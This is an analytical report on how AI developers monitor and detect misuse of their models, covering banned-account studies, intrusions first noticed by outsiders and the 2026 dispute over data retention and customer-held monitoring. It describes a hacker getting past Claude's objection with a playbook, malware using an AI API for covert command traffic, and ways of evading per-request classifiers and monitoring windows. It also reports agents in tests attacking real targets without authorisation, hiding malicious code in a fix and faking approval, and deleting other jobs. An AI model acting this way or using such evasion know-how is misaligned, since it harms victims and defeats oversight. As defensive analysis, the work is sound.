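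Developers learn of some wrongful bans through appeals. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. But nobody appeals when a developer fails to ban an attacker, so there is no matching figure for missed attackers.

### 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers, who work for Anthropic, chose these from a larger group banned for the same reason because they had enough detail on them to identify the attackers' methods. They summarised what each account had done and matched the actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques, which gave them 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

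They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three components: the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Many traditional risk formulas multiply their components, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. With addition, someone who used Claude to build working malware still gets a substantial score even if Anthropic knows of no victim. The score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

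The average score was 46.8. About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop tools such as malware. Only 54 accounts used it to move through a network after breaking in, and they averaged 56.4. GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage group, scored 100 with 30 techniques, although several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues attribute the group's score to its software, which linked many stages of an attack with little human involvement.

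The number of accounts that moved through networks may be small partly because Anthropic sees only what attackers do with Claude. An attacker who wrote malware with Claude and then ran the intrusion by hand, or with another company's model, would appear in this data only as someone who built tools.

The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues say that better detection may have contributed. If the real mix of attackers had stayed the same, Anthropic would have had to become about 2.5 times better at catching and documenting riskier accounts, relative to low-risk ones, to produce the whole rise. This is a rough estimate based on the ratio of riskier to low-risk accounts, which rose from about 0.50 to 1.28.

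That would be a large improvement, but Anthropic did add new detectors after several major cases during the year. More thorough investigations could also raise the scores without any change in what attackers did. If investigators found a victim they would previously have missed, the impact component would go up.

Some evidence suggests a real change in attackers' behaviour. Searches for user accounts on victims' systems became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while tool development fell by 12%. These shifts are modest, and the median number of techniques per account stayed at 16. Attackers probably moved towards riskier work, but it is unclear from the data how much of the rise came from that and how much from better detection.

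### Do attackers prefer Claude Code?

Guru and colleagues found that 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code. Attackers have good reasons to choose it, because it can run commands and comes with a working agent loop. API users have to build or download that software first.

But Anthropic can also see Claude Code sessions from start to finish, and the researchers picked accounts with plenty of detail. Suppose half of all attackers use Claude Code and half use only the API. If Anthropic could document 40% of the Claude Code users and 10% of the API users, Claude Code users would make up 80% of the accounts in the study, even though attackers had no preference.

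Attackers whose accounts have zero data retention (ZDR) would be especially hard to document, since Anthropic might have little more than classifier results for them. A study of banned accounts could also leave out attackers who use stolen API keys, because the account belongs to the victim and Anthropic can disable the key without banning the victim.

The study also found no significant difference in risk between attackers who used only the API, only the chat interface or only agentic coding tools. This is useful evidence against treating API users as less dangerous, but it covers only the API users Anthropic could document, and the others may differ. To tell whether attackers prefer Claude Code or Anthropic can just see its misuse more easily, outsiders would need to know how common Claude Code is among all the accounts Anthropic banned for cyberattacks, including the poorly documented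 ones, and among its customers in general.

### Intrusions that other people noticed

Cases that outsiders found first are valuable because they don't depend on the developer's own detectors. One of the best documented is a series of break-ins at Mexican government agencies that began in December 2025. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, discovered the break-ins while testing new ways to observe hackers online. The company found publicly available evidence, including long conversations with Claude about the attack. According to Gambit, the hacker stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records.

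The hacker had told Claude that the work was for a bug bounty, a reward for reporting security flaws. Claude objected when the instructions included deleting logs, because legitimate testers have no need to hide what they do. The hacker then stopped arguing and gave Claude a detailed playbook, which worked. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) reports, from records on the hacker's servers, that 1,088 prompts led to 5,317 commands in 34 sessions.

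That is more than 150 commands per session. The attack therefore ran in long sessions, rather than as small, innocent-looking tasks spread over thousands of accounts, and the conversations contained at least one explicit warning from Claude. A monitor that read whole sessions would have had a lot of evidence. Anthropic banned the accounts after investigating Gambit's claims, but it isn't public whether its classifiers had already flagged any of the activity.

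The hacker also turned to ChatGPT when Claude got stuck. Gambit says ChatGPT gave advice on moving through networks, while OpenAI says its tools refused the requests that broke its rules. OpenAI also says it identified the hacker's attempts, but doesn't say whether it did so before Gambit contacted it.

Gambit had a reason to publicise the case, because it announced $61 million in funding the same day. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no recent breaches, and the state of Jalisco denied that hackers had broken into its systems. Anthropic confirmed that someone misused Claude, so the evidence for the misuse is stronger than the evidence for the full scale of the theft.

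Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, began receiving reports of suspicious emails on 10 July 2025, according to The Hacker News' *CERT-UA Discovers LAMEHUG Malware* (2025). The emails impersonated ministry officials and carried malware, later named LAMEHUG, that used a language model to write its commands. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026) describes it as the first known malware to build a language model directly into its attack, and links it to the Russian hacking group APT28.

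The malware used a version of Alibaba's Qwen that anyone can download, and reached it through Hugging Face, a company that hosts models. Alibaba had trained the model but wasn't handling the requests, so even perfect monitoring of its own API would have missed them. Developers that release a model's weights give up this kind of oversight and leave any monitoring to the company that hosts the model.

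### Malware that used an API as a mailbox

A developer can also miss an attack because it barely involves a model. Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) describes malware that its incident response team found in July 2025 while investigating a break-in at another organisation. The malware communicated with its operators through OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building custom assistants that could store instructions and messages. It worked like this:

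1. The malware used an API key to request a list of the assistants in the attackers' OpenAI account.
2. It checked each assistant's description, which told it either to wait or to collect a new command.
3. If there was a command, the malware downloaded it as an encrypted message, deleted the message and the assistant, and ran the command on the infected computer.
4. It encrypted the result, stored it as a new message and created another assistant to tell the attackers that the result was ready.

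Anyone monitoring the victim's network would have seen traffic to a well-known AI company, while OpenAI would have seen a customer creating and deleting assistants. The malware never used a model to generate text, so a classifier that checks prompts and replies would have had nothing useful to analyze. Storing the messages for 30 days wouldn't have helped much either, because they were encrypted.

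Metadata might have helped OpenAI detect the misuse, because the malware named the assistants after infected computers, in a simple encoding, and an account that keeps creating assistants without using them is unusual. OpenAI identified and disabled an API key and account after Microsoft shared its findings. The two companies then investigated the attackers' API use together and confirmed that the account had made only limited calls.

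### The contractors' API key

An outside tip also revealed a weakness in Anthropic's own systems. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a few contractors at data-labelling companies, which hire people to rate or write text for training models, had exploited a flaw to get an Anthropic API key. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models, which was running without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons.

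ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's analysis of the document in which Anthropic disclosed the incident, adds that the access ran through the vendor's environment rather than the ordinary API. The case is therefore poor evidence about how well Anthropic monitors paying customers. It is better evidence that a developer can overlook unauthorised use of its own keys.

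A press report from the same month may describe the same incident. SiliconANGLE (2026) wrote on 22 April that members of an online forum had been using Mythos Preview regularly with the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor. Someone had supported the claim with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had reached its own systems.

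| Case | Who noticed first | How long it had gone on | What the company providing the model or API did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican government | Gambit Security | About a month, according to Gambit, or up to seven weeks, according to Check Point | Anthropic and OpenAI banned accounts, on dates they haven't given |
| LAMEHUG | Recipients of the emails and CERT-UA | Not known | Not known |
| SesameOp | Microsoft | The intruders had been in the network for several months, though perhaps not using OpenAI's API throughout | OpenAI disabled a key and an account after hearing from Microsoft |
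| Contractors' key | An outside tipster | Several weeks, about two of them with access to Mythos Preview | Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of learning about it |

The contractors' case is the only one with a precise response time. Anthropic took 90 minutes to respond but two weeks to notice, which is more than 200 times as long, so it could shorten the total far more by noticing sooner than by responding faster.

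### How much developers miss

These cases and the threat reports show that developers detect some serious misuse and miss some, sometimes for weeks. This evidence doesn't show which is more common.

In principle, outsiders' discoveries could be used to estimate how much misuse a developer catches. If security firms and victims found 20 campaigns on a developer's models, and the developer already knew about 15, a reasonable guess would be that it catches about 75% of such campaigns. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by marking the animals they catch on one visit and checking how many of those they catch on a second visit are already marked.

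The public cases are too few for this. It is often unclear what the developer already knew, and publication dates don't settle it. Microsoft's report on GTG-20006, the Russian espionage operation, came out two months before Anthropic's, but either company could have found the group first. Outsiders also tend to find attackers who are careless or whose victims notice something. The Mexican hacker left the conversations where strangers could read them, and a more careful hacker might have escaped detection by both Anthropic and Gambit.

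Developers could make a better estimate because they know when they first flagged each account. They could count how many of the campaigns outsiders reported they were already investigating, and publish the figure without revealing any customer's text. The estimate would still be too high if careless attackers were easy for everyone to find.

Developers can also recheck old records with a better detector. Anthropic had to do this after discovering that its biological-weapons classifiers had not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had roughly 133 million exchanges on these platforms to help train its models. The setting that switched off the classifiers also stopped the logging of anything they would have flagged.

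Because Anthropic still had the transcripts, it could use Claude Sonnet 5 to check everything people had written in them. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmful and harmless uses.

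This is one of the few cases in which a developer measured what a gap in its monitoring had let through. The result depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognised harmful biology, but it is much better than a guess. The case also supports the argument for keeping full records, since Anthropic had no flags to identify which transcripts to save. Despite the reassuring result, the company concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", according to The Next Web.

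### Harm that nobody intended

In nearly all these cases, someone deliberately misused a model or an API. An agent can also do damage that its customer never wanted. The invoice firm's agent, for instance, might delete old records because they were making the export fail. The firm would be the victim, so banning it would make no sense.

None of the cases described so far documents a developer using API monitoring to catch an honest customer's agent doing this. Developers may still have done it. Threat reports are about people who misuse models, so they would probably leave out accidents even if developers detected many. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions "agents autonomously engaging in destructive behavior", but in a description of sophisticated cyberattacks.

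The nearest example is a government test from late July 2026, in which the UK AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, including Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to ai.rud.is, the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, and in ten runs they acted against real targets without authorisation. In the most serious run, an agent hid malicious code inside a genuine fix for an open-source program, then used a second account to make it look as though someone else had approved the change.

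The institute reported this behaviour, and Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published its risk report in August. The models were running without their normal safeguards, so the test is weak evidence about whether Anthropic would have caught an ordinary customer's agent doing the same thing. It does show that the organisation running an agent can find out what went wrong before the developer does.

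Anthropic has also been slow to notice some of its own agents' behaviour. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, pointed out that incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests had gone undetected for about three months. Agents had reached real systems from what were meant to be simulations. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) gives a total of 141,006 runs, with three incidents in which agents hacked real websites.

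The letter argues that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. But Anthropic explains that these tests ran without the classifiers and monitoring it normally uses to prevent misuse. The episode is therefore stronger evidence that nobody was checking the tests than that the usual safeguards don't work. Transcripts of customers' agents likewise don't help until a person or software checks them for the right problem.

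In another incident, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents that could act without asking permission, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Monitoring covered none of this, and Anthropic found out only because the jobs disappeared. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to check this against.

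When Anthropic monitors its internal agents after the fact, it checks only a sample of some traffic. The blogger reports that one monitor covers 25% of consequential tool calls from common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal API traffic with tools. If a monitor sampled each request independently at the lower rate, it would have about a 6% chance of covering at least one of the 33 requests that the invoice job sends to the first developer. These rates apply to Anthropic's own use, and its classifiers for customers' misuse work differently.

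Those classifiers are poorly suited to catching accidents, however. They are built to detect forbidden content, such as instructions for making a weapon, and a command to delete the wrong records contains none. Another customer may want exactly the same command. To recognise the mistake, a developer would need to know what the firm had allowed the agent to do, and the firm may never have written that down in a prompt.

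Accidents should be easier to study than attacks in one respect, because honest customers aren't trying to hide anything, but researchers still need access to their traffic. In a 2026 pilot run by Anthropic, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, analysed about 250,000 Claude Code conversations. They all came from individual subscribers rather than Team, Enterprise or API customers, whose agents are more likely to have access to a company's live systems.

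## The 2026 dispute over mandatory retention

In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring customers of its most capable models to accept storage of their prompts and outputs for 30 days, even if they had negotiated zero data retention (ZDR). Many customers objected, and OpenAI said it would keep offering ZDR. Within three months, Anthropic was offering exemptions to some affected firms.

### From April to December

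OpenAI had already moved to restrict ZDR, though for far fewer customers. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published on 14 April, introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses less security work and can analyse compiled software without the source code. At first, only vetted security companies, organisations and researchers could use it. OpenAI warned that access to such models might come with limits on "no-visibility uses" such as ZDR. It was especially concerned about customers who came through other companies' platforms, where it might not know who the user was or what a request was for.

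This was a warning rather than a ban. OpenAI explains on a later help page that approval for its cyber programme is separate from ZDR and doesn't include it, so a customer could presumably apply for both. Approved customers may not resell their access or build it into products for outside users.

Anthropic's rule went much further. It took effect on 9 June, when the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 is on general sale with extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is available only to approved partners. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), written by the research firm Forrester for its clients, reported that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements for these models and that there was no opt-out. Customers could keep zero retention only by staying on older models.

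Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular. In its August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, it predicted "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. About a week later, on 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to let it check for misuse across requests while still offering ZDR. OpenAI argued that retention requirements conflict with many organisations' security obligations or their commitments to the people they serve.

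On 1 September, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers store the text themselves. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with ZDR, which ended the strict version of the rule after 12 weeks.

According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, 30-day storage remains the default for all the models on its list, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic added on 9 November. Eligible customers can temporarily use Fable 5.2 with ZDR, but only for their own internal business applications. Anthropic can change or withdraw this arrangement and has published no eligibility criteria.

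Bonifacic (2026) reported on 23 November, in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, that customers could start storing the text themselves late that month. The public beta covers Anthropic's own platform and the Amazon and Google clouds, with Microsoft's to follow, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). The text from customers who join must still be stored, but Anthropic doesn't have to store it.

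### Why Anthropic wanted the text

Anthropic's main argument is that its classifiers can miss an attack if they check each request separately. One of its examples is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. Espionage and extortion campaigns may also look harmless until software compares many requests. Pogorelec cites an operation against about 50 organisations in which an agent passed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

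OpenAI agreed with much of this. Aleah Houze, its head of product policy, told Axios that someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. The companies disagreed mainly about whether the developer had to keep the text of the conversations to connect them.

Anthropic also argued that storage protects customers. According to the security blogger at ai.rud.is, the August risk report describes attackers who used hijacked accounts and API keys against a customer's own systems, data, employees or clients. Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests. This is probably its best argument to a bank, because the bank would be the victim. But "several" is vague, and Anthropic must have been able to compare the requests in those cases. They show that comparison can work,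 but not how often thieves attack customers with ZDR.

The argument that retention would reduce false alarms is weaker. Anthropic's launch announcement, quoted in the forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, said the data would also help it "identify and reduce false positives". When Fable 5's safeguards block a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Opus 4.8, can answer instead. Forrester reports that this happens in under 5% of sessions and that Anthropic set the safeguards cautiously enough to catch some harmless requests. A drug company whose ordinary research kept triggering the safeguards would benefit if Anthropic could study the blocked requests.

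Anthropic could do much of that without keeping a month of everything a bank sends. It could use requests from customers on standard terms, or examples that the drug company chose to share. It should have plenty of false alarms to study, because misuse is so rare that even a good classifier flags mostly innocent customers.

The expected cost to Anthropic's business makes it more likely that the company believed its own safety argument. A developer looking for an excuse to collect training data would also have had little reason to promise, as Anthropic did, not to train on the text. But Anthropic could still have been wrong about how much text it needed.

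### The controls on stored text

Anthropic restricted and logged its staff's access to the retained text. It also offered eligible organisations logs of access to their data and the option to encrypt that data with a customer-managed key, which the customer can withdraw.

Withdrawing the key makes the stored text unreadable, which helps if someone steals it or the customer stops trusting Anthropic. The key gives less protection during normal monitoring, because Anthropic's software has to decrypt the text to analyse it. An access log helps a customer discover improper access afterwards but doesn't prevent it.

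Anthropic describes the 30-day retention period as a minimum and keeps text for longer if it is part of a safety investigation or if the law requires it. These exceptions are limited, so a commenter in the forum thread went too far in taking the company's promise to delete data "in almost all cases" to mean that it could keep anything for as long as it liked. But a customer can't predict which of its conversations a classifier will flag, so it can't promise its own clients that their text will be deleted after a month.

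ZDR isn't available in any workspace that can access a Covered Model. A firm that turned on storage to try Fable 5 would therefore have lost ZDR for older models in the same workspace, unless it moved that work elsewhere.

### What customers objected to

Much of the public record of customers' objections comes from Anthropic, which says it designed the replacement with more than 100 customers. It consulted a group whose members include the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs, Citi and other large US banks, and companies such as Mastercard and Salesforce. Anthropic was promoting its new product, so it had a reason to present the objections as problems the product solved. But the objections reflect badly on its June rule, so it probably didn't invent them.

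Many customers objected to letting Anthropic's staff read their text, even rarely. Rules in their industries tightly control who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or reports on drug safety. The customers accepted that a person should sometimes check a flag but wanted that person to be one of their own employees, with the right training and clearance.

Others worried that adding a company that stores sensitive data would mean telling all their customers, updating contracts and checking that the company's storage met their own rules. Snowflake, which stores and analyses data for other businesses, described confidentiality as a promise it makes to every customer. The invoice firm would face a smaller version of this problem. Its agent reads a client's code, so if the firm had promised the client that no AI company would store that code, it couldn't switch to Fable 5 without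 breaking that promise or asking the client to change the agreement.

Clients may not know that they need to ask. Forrester warned that any software supplier could start using Fable 5 overnight, before its customers had decided whether to adopt the model. It advised customers to add explicit AI and data terms to their supplier contracts.

Software companies also wanted to protect trade secrets. Factory, which builds coding agents, told Anthropic that its customers' code and data were some of their most valuable intellectual property. In the forum thread, one user wrote that "all traffic" from a coding agent is "basically your entire codebase". Agents also send the same material many times. If the invoice firm ran 100 jobs a day like the one described earlier, a 30-day store would hold about 3.6 billion tokens at any time, but only about 190 million of them would be distinct.

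A thief who broke into that store could take a month of the firm's work at once. Governments and courts can also demand text that a developer holds. Anthropic, for example, processes requests from governments and law enforcement agencies that can cover the content of conversations. A court can also stop a developer from deleting text on schedule, as happened to OpenAI in the *New York Times* case.

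Forrester suggested a more specific link to the government, noting that the 30-day period "lines up" with a White House order on companies voluntarily sharing new models with the government before release. This is weak evidence that officials would see customers' prompts, because the order concerns access to models. Ordinary legal requests are a better-documented risk.

When Anthropic announced the replacement, it said it was taking steps to address customers' feedback on "price, data retention, and safeguards", according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

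### Which rules forbid retention?

Fewer rules prohibit retention than customers often suggested. A developer's computers have to process a prompt to answer it, even under ZDR, so if a law forbids a bank to disclose a document to any outside company, the bank can't send it to Claude on any terms. If the law allows the bank to send the document, storing it mostly adds risks and duties for the bank to manage.

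A US hospital might prefer ZDR for patient data, for example, but HIPAA doesn't require it. HIPAA lets a hospital share patient records with a technology company that signs a contract to protect them. OpenAI allows customers with such a contract to process patient data on eligible features "even if data is retained". Anthropic also lets some customers with these contracts use Covered Models, depending on their configuration.

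CX Today also reports the objection that storage would breach the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The GDPR allows organisations to keep personal data only for as long as their purpose requires, and sets no fixed limit in days. Preventing fraud and protecting networks can be legitimate purposes, but Anthropic or its customer would have to justify keeping the data for 30 days. That could be difficult, because none of the detection experiments compared different storage periods.

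The GDPR also normally requires a company that processes personal data for a customer to follow the customer's instructions. If Anthropic decided to keep the text for its own safety work, it could become legally responsible for that use and need its own legal basis. These are serious difficulties for a European customer, but they don't amount to a general ban on retention.

The table gives the usual position, though a particular country, regulator or contract may be stricter.

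| Obligation | Does it forbid 30-day storage by a developer? | What storage may cost the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Legal privilege | Usually not, if the text stays confidential | Disputes over whether sharing the text gave up the privilege |
| HIPAA | No, with the right contract | Fewer features, more checks |
| Bank confidentiality | Usually not, but some material may need a regulator's approval before it leaves the bank | Vendor reviews, audits, separate systems for restricted material |
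| GDPR | Not in general, but someone must justify the purpose and the period | New notices, contracts and risk assessments |
| Trade secret law | No, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep the secret | More places to protect |
| A promise to clients that no vendor will store their data | Yes, until the clients agree to change it | Renegotiating every affected contract |

The clearest prohibition is therefore in the companies' own contracts. Companies can rewrite these, as Anthropic could reasonably reply, but a firm with thousands of clients might need months, and some clients would refuse, so for a product released that morning the contracts were as effective a barrier as a law.

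### Are regulated firms a likely source of misuse?

The rule affected only customers with ZDR, whom Anthropic or a cloud company had already approved. A cybercriminal seems unlikely to work openly at an established bank or hospital, and none of the public threat reports discussed earlier describes a regulated firm deliberately using Claude to attack others. If attackers were the only concern, Anthropic would have been adding storage for the customers whose data it least needed to keep.

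Stolen keys weaken this reply. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that in one year attackers run one in 1,000 standard accounts but only one in 100,000 approved ones, and that thieves steal a key from one in 2,000 accounts of either kind. Approval would then make deliberate misuse by the account's owner 100 times rarer. But the total risk would fall by only about two-thirds, from 1.5 to 0.51 per 1,000 accounts, because checking the owner doesn't prevent theft. The real rates could be higher or lower. A large bank has more keys to lose than a small firm, but probably also has a better security team.

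An honest firm's agents can also do things the firm never intended. Pogorelec reports that the new monitoring is meant to catch agents that exceed their users' intentions, for example by exploiting a flaw to get into an internal database. This could happen at a reputable bank too, and the bank's agents may be able to reach more valuable systems than most firms' agents can.

Resellers raise a separate concern, because the biology platform that used ZDR to hide its scientists' requests regained access through Anthropic's partners after a ban. Anthropic's temporary exemption covers only a firm's own internal applications, which should exclude most arrangements of that kind. But Anthropic also lets certain products built on Claude offer ZDR to their own eligible business customers, on agreed terms. The safety of that exception depends on how carefully those companies check who their customers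 are.

### Older models and rival developers

Anthropic left a large gap in its storage rule by exempting older models. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) states that the attackers in its cyber cases used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and that it found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. A rule covering only Fable and Mythos would not have given Anthropic any more text from those attacks.

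This doesn't prove that the rule was unnecessary. The cases run from December 2025 to August 2026, and Fable 5 was on sale for less than 12 weeks of that period. Its stronger safeguards may have stopped attackers, or the storage rule may have deterred them. Anthropic may also have missed some attacks. It could reasonably decide to monitor its strongest models more closely before anyone caused serious harm with them, but the attacks it had already found involved models for which customers could still have ZDR.

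The original rule limited what a thief could do with a stolen key, because a key from a workspace with ZDR couldn't reach Fable 5. The thief had to use an older model or find a key for a workspace where Anthropic or a cloud company stored the text. The September exemption removed this barrier for eligible customers, so someone who stole one of their keys could use Fable with no stored record unless a classifier flagged a request.

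Customers could also avoid the rule by switching to a rival. A bank that moved its agents to OpenAI would still have the same unreliable agents and poorly protected keys. Misuse might be no less common, but Anthropic could no longer see it. Whether the move made anyone safer would depend on how well OpenAI monitored the same work.

Attackers can choose from more models than a bank can. The blogger at ai.rud.is considers GLM 5.3, which has no comparable restrictions on access, to be as capable as Mythos 5. If this one person's opinion is right, the rule would have inconvenienced many honest firms while leaving determined attackers with a good alternative.

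### What competition did to the rule

Anthropic had warned that the rule would hurt it if competitors didn't follow, and it announced its partial retreat 13 days after OpenAI's preview. It had a lot to lose because, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, it gets most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

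However, OpenAI's announcement can't be the whole explanation. Kate Jensen, Anthropic's head of Americas, told CNBC that the company had spent hundreds of hours working with customers on an alternative. Consultations with more than 100 organisations would be hard to fit into 13 days, so Anthropic had almost certainly started earlier. Pressure from its own customers could have led Anthropic to build the new system even without OpenAI's announcement.

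Competition more plausibly explains the temporary exemption. If storing the text was "essential", as Anthropic had written in August, keeping the rule until the new system was ready would have been safer. By offering ZDR straight away, Anthropic accepted that some customers would use Fable without the cross-request monitoring it had said it needed. It may have judged these firms to be low-risk, but in that case a rule with exceptions would have been enough in June.

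OpenAI's position was also less absolute than the contrast in August suggested. Besides Safety Retention, OpenAI can use what it calls Private Retention to withdraw ZDR from a specific customer for a particular model. It then stores the text in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Unlike Safety Retention, Private Retention doesn't require any sign of severe risk. OpenAI can therefore impose storage on one customer at a time, which is less likely to cause a public dispute than a rule for everyone.

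Large customers gained the most from the outcome. Munish Kumar Sharma, the head of information security at Wells Fargo, said in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* that the bank had helped shape the safeguards "because our industry needs them". The bank's logs stay in an environment it manages, under its own keys. A small company like the invoice firm may have made equally strict promises to its clients, but it has less influence over a developer and may not qualify for an exemption. Customers who store the text themselves also have to pay their cloud company to store and move it.

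Almost 12 weeks passed between the September announcement and the reports that customers could store the text themselves. There is no public evidence that anyone misused Fable through an exempt customer's account during that time. But if someone did so in steps that each looked harmless, Anthropic would have had little chance of noticing, and it has no stored text to check now.

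## Monitoring records that the customer holds

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are both meant to fill this gap. The customer keeps the text, and software searches it for misuse without the developer's staff reading it. OpenAI says it will receive a short alert about suspected misuse, while Anthropic says its alerts go to the customer.

### Private Safety Processing

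In its August preview, OpenAI described a process that works roughly like this:

1. The customer's agent sends requests to a model, and OpenAI's existing classifiers check each one separately.
2. The prompts and replies go into storage that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store them itself, encrypted with a key that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have.
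3. Automated systems search related requests for patterns of misuse.
4. If they find one, OpenAI receives a safety signal that gives only a category and a severity. The customer receives the full alert.
5. OpenAI uses the signal to decide whether to act against the account. The customer investigates in its own systems and can send OpenAI some of the text if it wants to appeal.

OpenAI doesn't say how far back the software looks or exactly where it runs. It probably runs on the customer's infrastructure, because the text stays there and only signals come back.

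Bloomberg named Microsoft and Databricks among the early testers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. OpenAI planned to start the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September 2026. It is unclear whether OpenAI did either.

OpenAI also lets customers' software fetch safety alerts. *Retrieve a safety alert* lists three types for potentially unintended activity (data transfer, data access and destructive activity) and a fourth called "other". The first three fit an honest customer whose agent has exceeded its task, such as an invoice agent that deletes old records. For requests under zero data retention (ZDR), the field that would explain the alert is empty, so the customer must look in its own logs for the details. It isn't clear whether these alerts come from Private Safety Processing or from OpenAI's other checks.

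### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's system adds a second layer to the classifiers that check individual requests. Prompts and outputs go to the customer's cloud storage, and Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies after the transfer. Automated software then analyses a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen or leaked credentials.

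When the software finds a possible threat, it creates a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team can collect the case from its storage or through an API and load it into its existing security alert software. The team then decides what to do. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies cannot read the conversations.

Anthropic runs the software for customers who buy Claude through its own platform. On Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company runs the safeguards, and the data never leaves that company's environment. For customers who join, this answers a question that Anthropic's retention page left open.

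On Anthropic's own platform, the software may have to copy text out of the customer's storage to analyse it. Anthropic warns customers that their cloud provider may charge them for reading data and for moving it out of the provider's network (egress).

Customers can also encrypt the records with their own key. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* describes the company's general key feature, in which the customer creates the key in Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's key service and can remove Anthropic's access to it. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* adds that the customer's cloud logs record every operation Anthropic performs with the key. If the new system works the same way, a bank could see when Anthropic's software decrypted its records, but not what the software did with the text.

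*Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported the start of the public beta on 24 November. As of early December, only eligible organisations could join.

| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | Customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's in a planned option | Customer's Amazon or Google storage |
| Who controls the key | Customer, at least in the planned option | Customer, if it chooses to |
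| Who runs the analysis | OpenAI's software, probably where the text is | Anthropic, Amazon or Google |
| How far back it looks | Not stated | A rolling window of unstated length |
| What the developer receives | Category and severity | Unclear |
| What the customer receives | Full alert | Safety Case |
| Who can read the text | Customer, and OpenAI if the customer shares it | Customer |
| Who can stop the activity | OpenAI or the customer | Customer, or Anthropic if it finds out |

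### One stolen key, three sessions, ten days

Suppose the invoice firm has one of these arrangements and a thief copies its API key. The thief's agent lists the machines on another company's network on day 1, tests some passwords on day 5, and copies files to an outside server on day 10. Each session could pass for routine administration, and no classifier flags any single request.

To see all three sessions together, the software has to look back ten days. A seven-day window would contain only the first two sessions or the last two. Help Net Security points out that Anthropic hasn't disclosed the length of its window, so outsiders can't tell what an attacker could hide by spacing out the work. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, a September 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that customers will have to store the text for the same 30 days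 as before. If the software searches all of it, the thief would have to leave a little over two weeks between sessions to keep all three from appearing together.

Suppose the software in Private Safety Processing detects the attack on day 10. OpenAI would learn that the firm's account had triggered an alert, such as one for a severe cyberattack, and could suspend the account immediately. But it couldn't tell whether the attack came from a thief, a dishonest employee or an authorised security tester. The firm could find out by comparing the alert with its own logs, because requests that the firm's software never sent must have come from someone else. OpenAI's staff couldn't make that comparison even if they had all the text.

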